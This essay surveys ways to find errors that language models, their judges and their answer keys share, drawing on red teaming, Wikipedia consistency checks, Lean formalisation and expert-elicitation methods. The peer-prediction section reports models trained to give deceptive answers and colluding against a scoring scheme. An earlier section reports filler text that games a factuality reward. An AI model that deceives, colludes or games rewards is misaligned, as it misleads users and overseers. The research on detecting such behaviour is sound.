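The whole loop depends on step 3. Suppose a Wikipedia paragraph repeated the false claim that a punctured ampule is good for one hour. GPT-4o would write a question with "one hour" as the accepted answer. The program would mark a model that gave that answer correct and search elsewhere, but it would record an error for a model that answered "use it immediately".

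Song and colleagues had five students check 1,000 of the questions, and all of them passed. The students were checking whether each answer agreed with the Wikipedia paragraph that GPT-4o had used to write it. This is a good test of whether GPT-4o read the paragraph correctly, but it would not catch errors in Wikipedia itself.

Such a search can even be worse than a random one at finding errors that the model and the judge share. Suppose there are two subjects with 100 claims each. In one, the judge is always right and the model gets 40 claims wrong. In the other, the model and the judge share 40 false beliefs and disagree on only 2 claims. The measured error rates are 40% and 2%, so the program spends nearly all its remaining queries on the first subject. A random search would have divided its queries equally, and someone who later reviewed them by hand might have noticed a shared error.

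Training has the same weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a training method that rewards a model for claims that a judge finds supported. Irrelevant filler raised the reward because the formula counted every supported claim and gave little weight to relevance. Using a different model as the judge also changed the scores, and the new judge was more lenient on TruthfulQA.

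Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing it with people. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), for example, a judge scored 0.936 for agreement with human annotators on 100 examples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The comparison left out examples on which the two annotators disagreed about accuracy. This is a normal way to get a clean comparison, but it would also have excluded any example where only one annotator knew that a popular answer was false. When the judge and both annotators accept the same false answer, the agreement score goes up.

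Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested model judges on verified records of AI agents doing hospital tasks, both with and without planted errors. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records as faulty and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Access to the clinical evidence made the judges significantly more reliable. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18.

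For mathematics, AutoBencher has GPT-4 write a short program along with each question and uses the program's output as the accepted answer, so the answer comes from computation rather than the judge's beliefs. Most claims about medicine, history or society can't be checked by running a program.

### Changing what earns the reward

One fix is to pay searchers only after adjudication. A searcher submits a claim that the model and the evaluators both accept, and gets the bounty if independent evidence later shows that the claim is false. *Beat the Machine* and ERROR both withhold some of the money until somebody has checked the finding, so the payment arrangement is known to work. It is untested for shared errors, and it would be slower because adjudication can take weeks instead of hours. Attenberg and colleagues found that even a few hours' delay left workers unsure how they were doing, which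 is a reason to copy their provisional points.

The bounty would also have to be large. If a submission takes one hour to prepare and 1 in 50 is right, a prize of 2,500 francs averages 50 francs an hour. Few people will accept those odds without some base pay, which ERROR already gives to reviewers who find nothing.

An easier fix is to reward searchers for showing that a claim's support is weak, or that all of it traces back to one source. They could earn this part of the reward quickly, before anyone knew whether the claim was false. In February 2025, ERROR shared an analysis of a 2017 clothing industry report that may have added $460 billion instead of subtracting it. European rules on reusing and recycling clothes may rest on that figure. A searcher who followed the citations back to the report could have flagged the figure without knowing anything about textiles.

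Nobody appears to have tested this kind of reward either. Its obvious weakness is that most claims with a single source are true. A searcher could keep earning rewards for correct claims, such as the birthplaces of minor poets that each appear in only one reference work. AutoBencher's rule about importance would help by limiting the reward to claims that many people read or rely on.

The most direct fix is to give challengers a list of claims that the judge and the model both accept with high confidence, and have them make the best case against each one, whatever they themselves believe. The closest existing work is *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, which extracts simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions and challenges crowd workers to find exceptions. For a model trained on black dogs, the rule might be "if it is white, it is a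 cat", and a worker would only have to think of a white dog. That study covered errors that people can recognise on sight, and using challengers against errors that the judge and the model share is untested.

In the 1,000-question benchmark, the model and the key agree on 895 answers, of which 40 are false, so random checks would find about one error in every 22 answers. Suppose that challengers make a serious case against half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones. Adjudicators would then receive about 106 cases, of which 20, or roughly one in five, would be real errors. They would have far fewer claims to check for each error found, but both rates are guesses. A language model can write a fluent case against almost anything, and if it did so for all 855 true claims, the challenges would no longer help adjudicators find the errors. Challengers should therefore have to name a record,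 a calculation or an experiment that could settle the matter, and lose part of their fee if the result goes against them.

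## Using models to check published human knowledge

Red teaming starts from a model's answers. A search can also start from the papers and encyclopaedias that models learn from, because an error found there can become a test question. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, give an example that shows how this could work:

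1. A model splits a published text into short claims that someone could check separately. One such claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492, became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515.
2. The model looks for a conflict with other published text, or for a faulty step in the argument behind the claim. Here it finds a Wikipedia table that dates the title to 1492.
3. Someone adjudicates. In this case the table is wrong. Since 1492 is the year of the duke's birth, an editor may have copied the wrong date.
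4. The evaluator asks models when the title began, without suggesting an answer and with web search turned off. A model that consistently answers 1492 has probably learned the error. If a benchmark's answer key also gives 1492, the error is shared.

The fourth step matters because most published mistakes, like many key errors, are only one author's slip.

### Mistakes within a single paper

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 reviewer listed possible mistakes. A second removed likely false alarms and marked mistakes that might change a paper's results or mislead its readers. The researchers instructed both to report only mistakes with a clear right or wrong answer, such as a miscalculation, an invalid step in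 a proof or a table that contradicts the text, and to ignore novelty, importance and writing quality. The checker cost less than $0.50 per paper.

It detected an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Longer files could explain some of the rise, because NeurIPS didn't require authors to put appendices in the main file until 2024–25. But the number also rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

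Some of these detections are false alarms. To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers with at least one possibly serious flag, reviewed all 316 flags in them, and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They were judging their own tool, and they left out papers with only minor flags, so the precision for the whole sample may differ. Some false alarms came from misread files. In one case, the text-recognition software had dropped a square root sign from a correct formula.

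The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive. Many of the others were like the inconsistency in one paper that reports 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Such mistakes are worth correcting but are unlikely to give anyone a false belief about the world.

One of the substantive mistakes shows why the third step is necessary. A 2021 paper included a theorem about a method that turns graphs (networks of linked points) into numbers. According to the theorem, different graphs always give different outputs if each of the method's component functions gives different outputs for different inputs. The checker found a faulty step in the proof. A theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, so a human reviewer looked for a counterexample and found one. It uses two graphs, each with two unlinked points, labelled 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and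 3 in the second. The method relabels the points by swapping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then pools the old and new labels without regard to order. Both graphs give the pool 0, 1, 2, 3, so the theorem is false.

Another paper overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold, and the checker caught it. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the right size in training. When a checker compares papers with what it learned in training, it can only find errors it doesn't share. Checking a derivation is more promising, because a model can find an invalid step even if it accepts the conclusion.

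### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopaedia for anything that contradicts it. It alternates between searching and judging what it finds, so the results can guide the next search. It also looks up background to distinguish people with the same name, and explains specialist terms to the human reviewer. In a small trial, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

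Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 as contradicting another fact there, and people confirmed 23. The researchers estimate that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

The estimate measures the share of Wikipedia's facts that are inconsistent with others, not the share that are false. When two facts conflict, both count as inconsistent, although often only one is wrong. Some contradictions are only differences of definition, and a false statement doesn't count if every article repeats it. In a larger collection of 331 inconsistent facts, more than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total were off by one, often in a date.

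Some of these contradictions already appear in benchmarks. FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark, labels claims by whether Wikipedia supports them. For 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported, another Wikipedia article would have justified the opposite label. In AmbigQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia, 4.0% of the answers conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. These items are good candidates for the fourth step, because models also train on Wikipedia.

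### Solved problems listed as open

A reference work can also be wrong about what people know. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, each with a label such as "open" or "solved". In practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave all 700 problems then labelled open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini. It returned 212 answers that its own verifier considered potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them:

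| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misreading of the problem or a faulty statement of it | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |

People had already solved 8 of those 13. Aletheia found five of the solutions in the literature. It solved the other three problems itself, and human auditors then found earlier solutions. Problem 1089, for instance, was listed as open, but an offhand remark in a 1981 article answers it, though its writers seem not to have noticed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had earlier reported published solutions to 10 other problems that the database had not labeled "solved".

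An evaluator who used the database to write the question "Has anyone solved Erdős problem 1089?" would have made "no" the accepted answer, and a model that had learned the database's label would have agreed. Shared errors of this kind are unusually easy to settle because the evidence is already in print. Even so, Feng and colleagues report that their longest and hardest step was checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one stage they had counted nine new solutions, but the final number was five.

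### Errors found while putting mathematics into Lean

Translating a paper into Lean exposes gaps that human readers pass over, because every step has to follow from a stated assumption. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated part of a widely cited 2006 paper about an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it looked easy to formalise and unlikely to be wrong, but found that its main theorem on stability is false.

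The theorem is supposed to determine when the model's energy has a lower limit. In any one direction, the energy at distance K is aK + bK², where a and b depend on the direction. If a is negative and b is positive, the lowest energy is −a²/(4b). Stability requires a single lower limit for all directions, which is easy to overlook when b gets close to zero. With a = −t and b = t³, for example, the lowest energy is −1/(4t), which is −2.5 at t = 0.1 and −25 at t = 0.01. It keeps falling as t approaches zero, so no single limit holds for all directions, even though each has its own.

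The 2006 theorem fails in this borderline region, where an unstable model can satisfy the theorem's condition. Tooby-Smith doesn't expect the error to have much effect on later work, since many physicists use only a simpler part of the analysis that the error leaves intact. Even so, finding an error in one of the first physics papers checked this way is worrying.

Retelling a result can also drop a condition, as in the Cluster Editing example. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a much-cited theorem about a kind of trial-and-error learning. The usual retelling of the theorem omits an assumption that keeps the learning process within bounds, and without that assumption the process can grow without limit. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, lists changes through repetition among the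 reasons a formal statement can be wrong. Retold results are especially suitable for testing models because the short version probably appears more often in their training data than the full one.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of 27,939 papers that AI had translated into Lean, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), counts 1,109 of these papers, about 4%, with a record headed "Refuted Key Results". One of them assumes that a measure of error always reaches its minimum. The AI's counterexample is a curve that gets ever closer to zero without touching it. Adding the missing condition repairs the proof.

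Nobody knows how many of the 1,109 contain real errors. According to the records, Google DeepMind has not yet contacted the original authors, and its *Formal Papers* website warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes translation mistakes that Lean experts found soon after Meta announced it had put 26 textbooks into Lean. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalise a famous classification in algebra, keeps separate categories for defects in the source and bad translations. Anyone who turns Lean failures into test questions should also separate the two.

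### From a scanned page into language models

Researchers have traced at least one error from old papers into models. No technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, although the phrase sounds like one. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested to Retraction Watch (2025) that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" was directly across from "electron microscopy". Software reading straight across the page would have joined them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found a second likely source. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the phrase in English in 2017 and 2019.

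Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving each one snippets of the original papers and recording how it continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

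The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not that they believed the technique was real. A model that continues a faulty text may just be imitating it. Asking what vegetative electron microscopy is, or which kinds of electron microscopy exist, would be a better test of belief. Some people accepted the phrase, at least for a while. It had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025, and the publisher Elsevier tried to defend it before issuing a correction.

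### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accepted claims are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It raises 90 real alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are real. Most of the alarms are false even though the checker classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, because true claims outnumber false ones 99 to 1.

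The proportion depends heavily on how common errors are:

| False claims in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

This helps explain why precision varies so much between studies. Bianchi and colleagues looked for any objective mistake in long technical papers, where mistakes are common, and 83% of the flags they reviewed were real. For CLAIRE, the figure was 52%. In the Erdős study, 8 of the 200 graded answers (4%) showed that a problem labelled open already had a solution. Widely accepted false claims are probably rarer than slips in conference papers, so searches for shared errors are likely to have low precision.

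If an expert needs 10 hours to settle each alarm, settling all 585 will take 5,850 hours, or 65 hours per error found. That is slow, but checking claims at random would take 1,000 hours per error.

Most of the 585 alarms are wrong, but they are only candidates, and their usefulness depends on how quickly someone can dismiss the bad ones. A sceptic could fairly say that the unchecked alarms are mainly crank claims, and anyone who published them as discoveries would deserve that criticism. This is why the Formal Papers records need so much caution.

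In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and all of those mistakes were real. One of the five was a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, in which a proof was wrong but the theorem still seems to hold. A specific counterexample takes a few minutes to verify, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

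Like human challengers, a checker should have to support each alarm with a counterexample, a calculation or a source. Suppose a six-minute look at this evidence rules out 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones. These first looks take about 59 hours and leave about 140 alarms for full adjudication. Total review time falls from 5,850 hours to about 1,450, or 16 hours per error. The first reviewer should reject an alarm only when its evidence fails, for example because the calculation is wrong or the source is about the wrong person. A reviewer who rejects alarms for sounding implausible will first discard those about shared errors.

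Catching 90% of the false claims is a generous assumption. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught 60% of the mistakes they planted, which nobody believed. In a comment on Castillo-Ramirez's post, Michael Rozynski pointed out that models learn from a literature that contains errors, so they may miss more than people expect. Daniel Tan replied that later training uses automated checkers and human verifiers to correct such errors. His reply is a good answer for mathematics, but it is weaker for claims that only people can verify, since the verifiers may share the false belief. If the checker caught only 20 of the 100 false claims and raised as many false alarms as before, 4% of its alarms would be real. Without the quick first look, experts would spend about 260 hours for each error found, still about a quarter of the time random checking would take.

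## Questioning experts so that well-founded dissent shows

A program that checks published text can't find an error if nobody has written down the evidence against it. A few specialists may still know it is wrong, and an evaluator can look for them by questioning experts. But the usual way of combining experts' answers is to take the majority's, which discards the answers that would expose an error that most of them share.

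Majority voting works well when experts err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if a misconception is so common that each expert has only a 40% chance, the majority of a panel of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 only about 2%. On such questions, adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely, and the votes alone don't show whether a question is one of these.

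### Private estimates and Delphi panels

Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining probabilities and reasons from specialists. For finding shared errors, a sensible procedure is:

1. Each expert answers alone, before any discussion, with a probability or a range instead of a bare yes or no.
2. Each expert writes down what the answer rests on, such as a measurement, a document, a textbook or a colleague's word.
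3. The experts read one another's reasons, discuss them, and answer again in private.
4. The evaluator keeps both sets of answers and reports the reasons behind any that were far from the rest.

The second step is useful even when everyone agrees, because it can show that they all learned the claim from the same source.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, follows part of this procedure. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends round a summary, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity protects a junior expert from a famous one, but the summary still shows everyone the majority answer. Suppose nine pharmacists answer "60 minutes" and one, who has read the standard, answers "zero". The coordinator reports a median of 60 with almost no spread. If the tenth pharmacist concludes she misread something and changes her answer, the final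 report will record unanimous agreement.

Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review of Delphi studies concluded that the method is very good at producing consensus, but that much of this consensus comes from pressure to conform. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review was more favourable, finding that in most studies the final answers were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions. Both conclusions can be right, because people who move towards the median usually improve their answers, but make them worse on the few questions where the median is wrong, which are the ones that matter here. An evaluator can keep most of the benefit by ending the rounds when answers stop changing, whether or not the experts agree, and by always keeping the first-round answers.

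### How sure experts should be

Physicists report their uncertainty more carefully than most people, but they have still underestimated it. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) compared old measurements with much better later ones and found that the reported uncertainties had consistently been too small.

In 1929, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended 299,796 km/s, give or take 4. In 1941 he recommended 299,776, with the same margin. The modern value is 299,792.458, so the newer recommendation was worse than the older one and missed by about four times its stated error. Several laboratories had agreed on the lower value in the meantime. One likely reason is that researchers search their apparatus for faults only until they get the number they expect.

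Birge's 1929 value for the charge of the electron was 4.770 ± 0.005 in the units of the day. The modern figure is 4.803, which is higher by more than six times the stated error. Robert Millikan had measured the charge by watching oil drops fall through air, using a figure for the air's viscosity that was too low. Physicists noticed the mistake when a different method, based on X-rays and crystals, gave a higher charge.

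An expert's stated confidence is poor evidence by itself. It becomes more useful if the evaluator knows how often the true value fell within the ranges that expert gave for past estimates.

### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke turned this idea into a system of weights, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Among the real questions, the analyst includes calibration questions, typically 10 or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

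The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's ranges are honest, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the actual shares sᵢ. With N calibration questions, the calibration score is

C = probability that χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where χ² is a standard statistical distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst usually sets the cut-off where the combined forecast would have done best on the calibration questions.

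Here is a made-up panel with 20 calibration questions and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | Truths in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 45% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 1.24 | 55% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0004 | 0% |

C gives the narrowest ranges and sounds the most knowledgeable, but half the true values fell outside them. A and B would still have all the weight if the panel had eight more experts like C, even though C and those eight would win a majority vote.

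In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. Unsurprisingly, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them on the questions used to set the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still had the better combined score in 26 of the 33. Its ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was evaluating his own method, but this is more validation than most ways of combining opinions have had.

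The method's weak point for this purpose is its calibration questions. An analyst can only use questions whose answers somebody already accepts, so an expert can score well by knowing the field's standard beliefs, including the false ones. If an accepted answer is wrong, the method gives less weight to an expert who answered correctly. Questions about unpublished measurements are safer than questions about textbook facts, because experts can't recite the answers.

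### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer. They then selected the answer that was more popular than people had predicted, a method that needs no calibration questions.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because they knew it was a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who knew this also tended to know that others would get it wrong, while the people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them.

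Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. In the real one, 60% of people say yes. In a world where Philadelphia was the capital, 90% would. Respondents know these percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they all start with a two-in-three chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and then treat their own hunch as evidence. For someone whose hunch is yes, the chance becomes

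(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 75%.

That person predicts that 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5% of people will say yes. Someone whose hunch is no puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at a third, and so predicts 70%.

| Answer | People out of 100 | Confidence in own answer | Predicted share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 75% | 82.5% |
| No | 40 | 67% | 70% |

A 60% majority says yes. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't change the result, since yes gets 60 × 0.75 = 45 and no gets about 27. But the average prediction was that 22.5% would say no, and 40% did, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

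Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals it made 48% fewer. After correction for lucky guesses, it also did best when 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant and when gallery professionals judged the prices of paintings. The professionals were too reluctant to call any painting expensive. An average professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 painting to be worth over $30,000, while the majority had only a 10% chance. The rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" once about a quarter of them chose it.

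The improvement on general knowledge was only 14%, partly because respondents mostly predicted that others would split about evenly. The questions also unusually favoured a rule that overturns majorities. Every question about a capital named the state's most populous city, and the researchers chose the trivia so that the majority was wrong about half the time. On ordinary questions, where majorities are usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers it could overturn.

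Suppose 3% of a sample believe that the moon landings were faked, and people predict on average that 2% will. "Faked" is the surprisingly popular answer. Ideal respondents would not make this mistake, but real people are bad at estimating small percentages. An evaluator should therefore use the rule to find candidates, not to decide what is true.

The rule fails completely when nobody holds the correct view. If 100 pharmacists all answer "one hour" and all expect everyone else to say the same, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so no answer is more common than predicted. Asking doctors in 1980 what caused stomach ulcers would have had much the same result. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They guarantee only that the rule finds the best answer given the respondents' evidence, which may be misleading.

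### Paying for honest minority answers

People who know that their view is unpopular may hide it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had earlier proposed a way to reward them for giving it. Each respondent r picks one answer k and predicts the share y of people who will pick each possible answer. Let x̄ₖ be the actual share for answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. The score is

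ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼʳ / x̄ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. The first term rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted. The second is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, which is zero for a perfect one, and α sets its size.

In the Philadelphia example with α = 1, a person who says yes scores −0.25 for the answer and −0.14 for the prediction. A person who says no scores +0.61 and −0.02. Each person in the minority, who said no, scores almost a full point more in total, and calculating the scores does not require knowing the capital of Pennsylvania.

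Prelec showed that a truthful answer gives the highest expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority, because holding an opinion is itself some evidence that it is more common than others think. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and reason correctly about probabilities. Respondents also have to believe that honesty improves their expected score, and few will work that out from the formula. Lehmann's (2024) review of such mechanisms suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. An evaluator with a panel of specialists probably only needs to ask for answers and predictions anonymously.

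### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method to language models. It tests whether one model's answer helps to predict another's:

1. A third model, the predictor, reads a question and estimates the probability that model T will give the answer it gave.
2. The predictor reads model S's answer to the same question and makes the estimate again.
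3. Model S earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The program repeats this for every pairing of models and every predictor, then adds up each model's scores.

If S's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, S earns ln 2.5 = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, S loses 0.69. The program can calculate these scores without the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from a predictor with only 0.135 billion parameters, but training on them worked better than training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion.

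They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the predictor's size. The researchers explain that a weak predictor can't solve the question itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a misleading one does more damage. But the results varied between models. A 0.36-billion-parameter predictor scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model acted as predictor for two copies of itself, the figure was 53.1%, barely better than chance.

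The theory behind the method guarantees only that honesty is a stable strategy, meaning that no model gains by deceiving when the others are honest and all of them share the same background beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, and prove that a large and varied enough pool of models can approximately replace it. They have no guarantee against collusion. In one test with four models, the scores favoured deception once two of the models were deceptive, although a much weaker predictor did better in a similar test.

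A shared error resembles collusion, except that nobody intends it. Suppose four models answer honestly. Three say that an opened ampule lasts one hour, and the fourth correctly says to use it immediately. The predictor starts by giving "one hour" a probability of 0.6. Reading one of the wrong answers raises this to 0.8, which gives that model a score of 0.29. Reading the correct answer instead lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3, which gives the fourth model a score of −0.69, so the only correct model gets the lowest score.

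Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can help predict less informed ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip. This could help the fourth model if its answer explained that people often confuse the rule for ampules with the rule for vials. An evaluator could ask for such explanations. Without them, the results are a reason for caution about facts that people repeat to one another. The correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

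### Ryan Williams's odds

The refutation of ETH and its stronger version, SETH, in October 2026 is a rare chance to score an expert who dissented. In January of that year, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) still described SETH as a well-accepted hypothesis.

Ryan Williams had believed for years that SETH was false. He said so in the slides for *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a talk he gave while at Stanford, and called this the minority opinion. In 2018 he published probabilities for many open questions in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, giving ETH a 70% chance of being true and SETH 25%. The table compares his Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two imaginary colleagues.

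| Forecaster | ETH true | SETH true | Error on ETH | Error on SETH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | 25% | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Firm believer | 95% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Williams did far better than the believer but slightly worse than someone with no opinion, because he too expected ETH to hold. One refutation settled both questions, so this is a single test. The test also favored Williams, because a proof of SETH would have shown that P is not equal to NP, which is the most famous open problem in the field, and nobody was close to proving that. Williams joked in his slides that his chances of being proved wrong in his lifetime were nil. When a belief is much easier to refute than to prove, the cases settled early will make dissenters look more accurate than they are.

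The reasons on each side are more informative than the score. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a note that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier, when he thought ETH was true. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence, and that it was his opinion. He gave the same reasons for believing in two other limits, one on how fast an algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and one on how fast it can find the shortest routes between all points in a network. Anthropic's models narrowly broke both limits at about the same time as ETH was disproved. A fourth hardness assumption that Gasarch favoured turned out to be true.

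Williams explained his view in an interview, Peterman's *MIT Complexity Theorist*. Similar problems had algorithms much faster than trying every possibility, and he saw no reason why this one should be an exception. He also thought that most surprises in his field were algorithms faster than anyone expected, while proofs that a problem was hard usually confirmed what everyone already believed. He added that SETH was convenient to believe because it implied that many textbook algorithms were the best possible.

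This kind of argument did not persuade Williams's colleagues. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Lance Fortnow called Williams's 20% chance that P equals NP "nearly 20% too high". He compared citing past surprises to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. The dispute is still open, since the refutation of ETH does not settle P versus NP. But Williams had already moved his estimate towards the majority view. He told Peterman that he first put the chance that P and NP differ at about 75%, then raised it to 80% after his college classmate Scott Aaronson objected. This small change shows why an evaluator should record an expert's estimate before the expert's friends see it.

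The surprisingly popular rule might not have flagged SETH. Williams's dissent was public, so his colleagues could have predicted it accurately, and the rule detects only dissent that is more common than people predict. Asking for reasons would have worked better, because neither Gasarch nor Williams had a proof.

Dissent can also be useful before anyone knows whether it is right. Williams spent more than a decade trying to refute SETH without success. One failed attempt in 2010 led him to a method for analysing a family of circuits, and the next day he used it to solve a notorious open problem about what those circuits can't compute.

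### Adversarial collaboration

When two experts disagree on a question that data can settle, the evaluator can ask them to design the test together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. The opponents write down each claim in words both accept, find a measurement on which their predictions differ, and agree in advance what each result would mean. A neutral third person usually runs the project or settles disputes, and the opponents publish whatever they find.

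Kahneman took part in an adversarial collaboration himself. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year, a figure that newspapers and books repeated widely. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 among the least happy 15% or so of people, but kept rising for most others. The 2010 survey couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy, because it asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day and a large number of people reported being happy.

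Neither side would likely have found this alone, because each had data that supported its own conclusion. The agreement made them look for an explanation that fitted both datasets.

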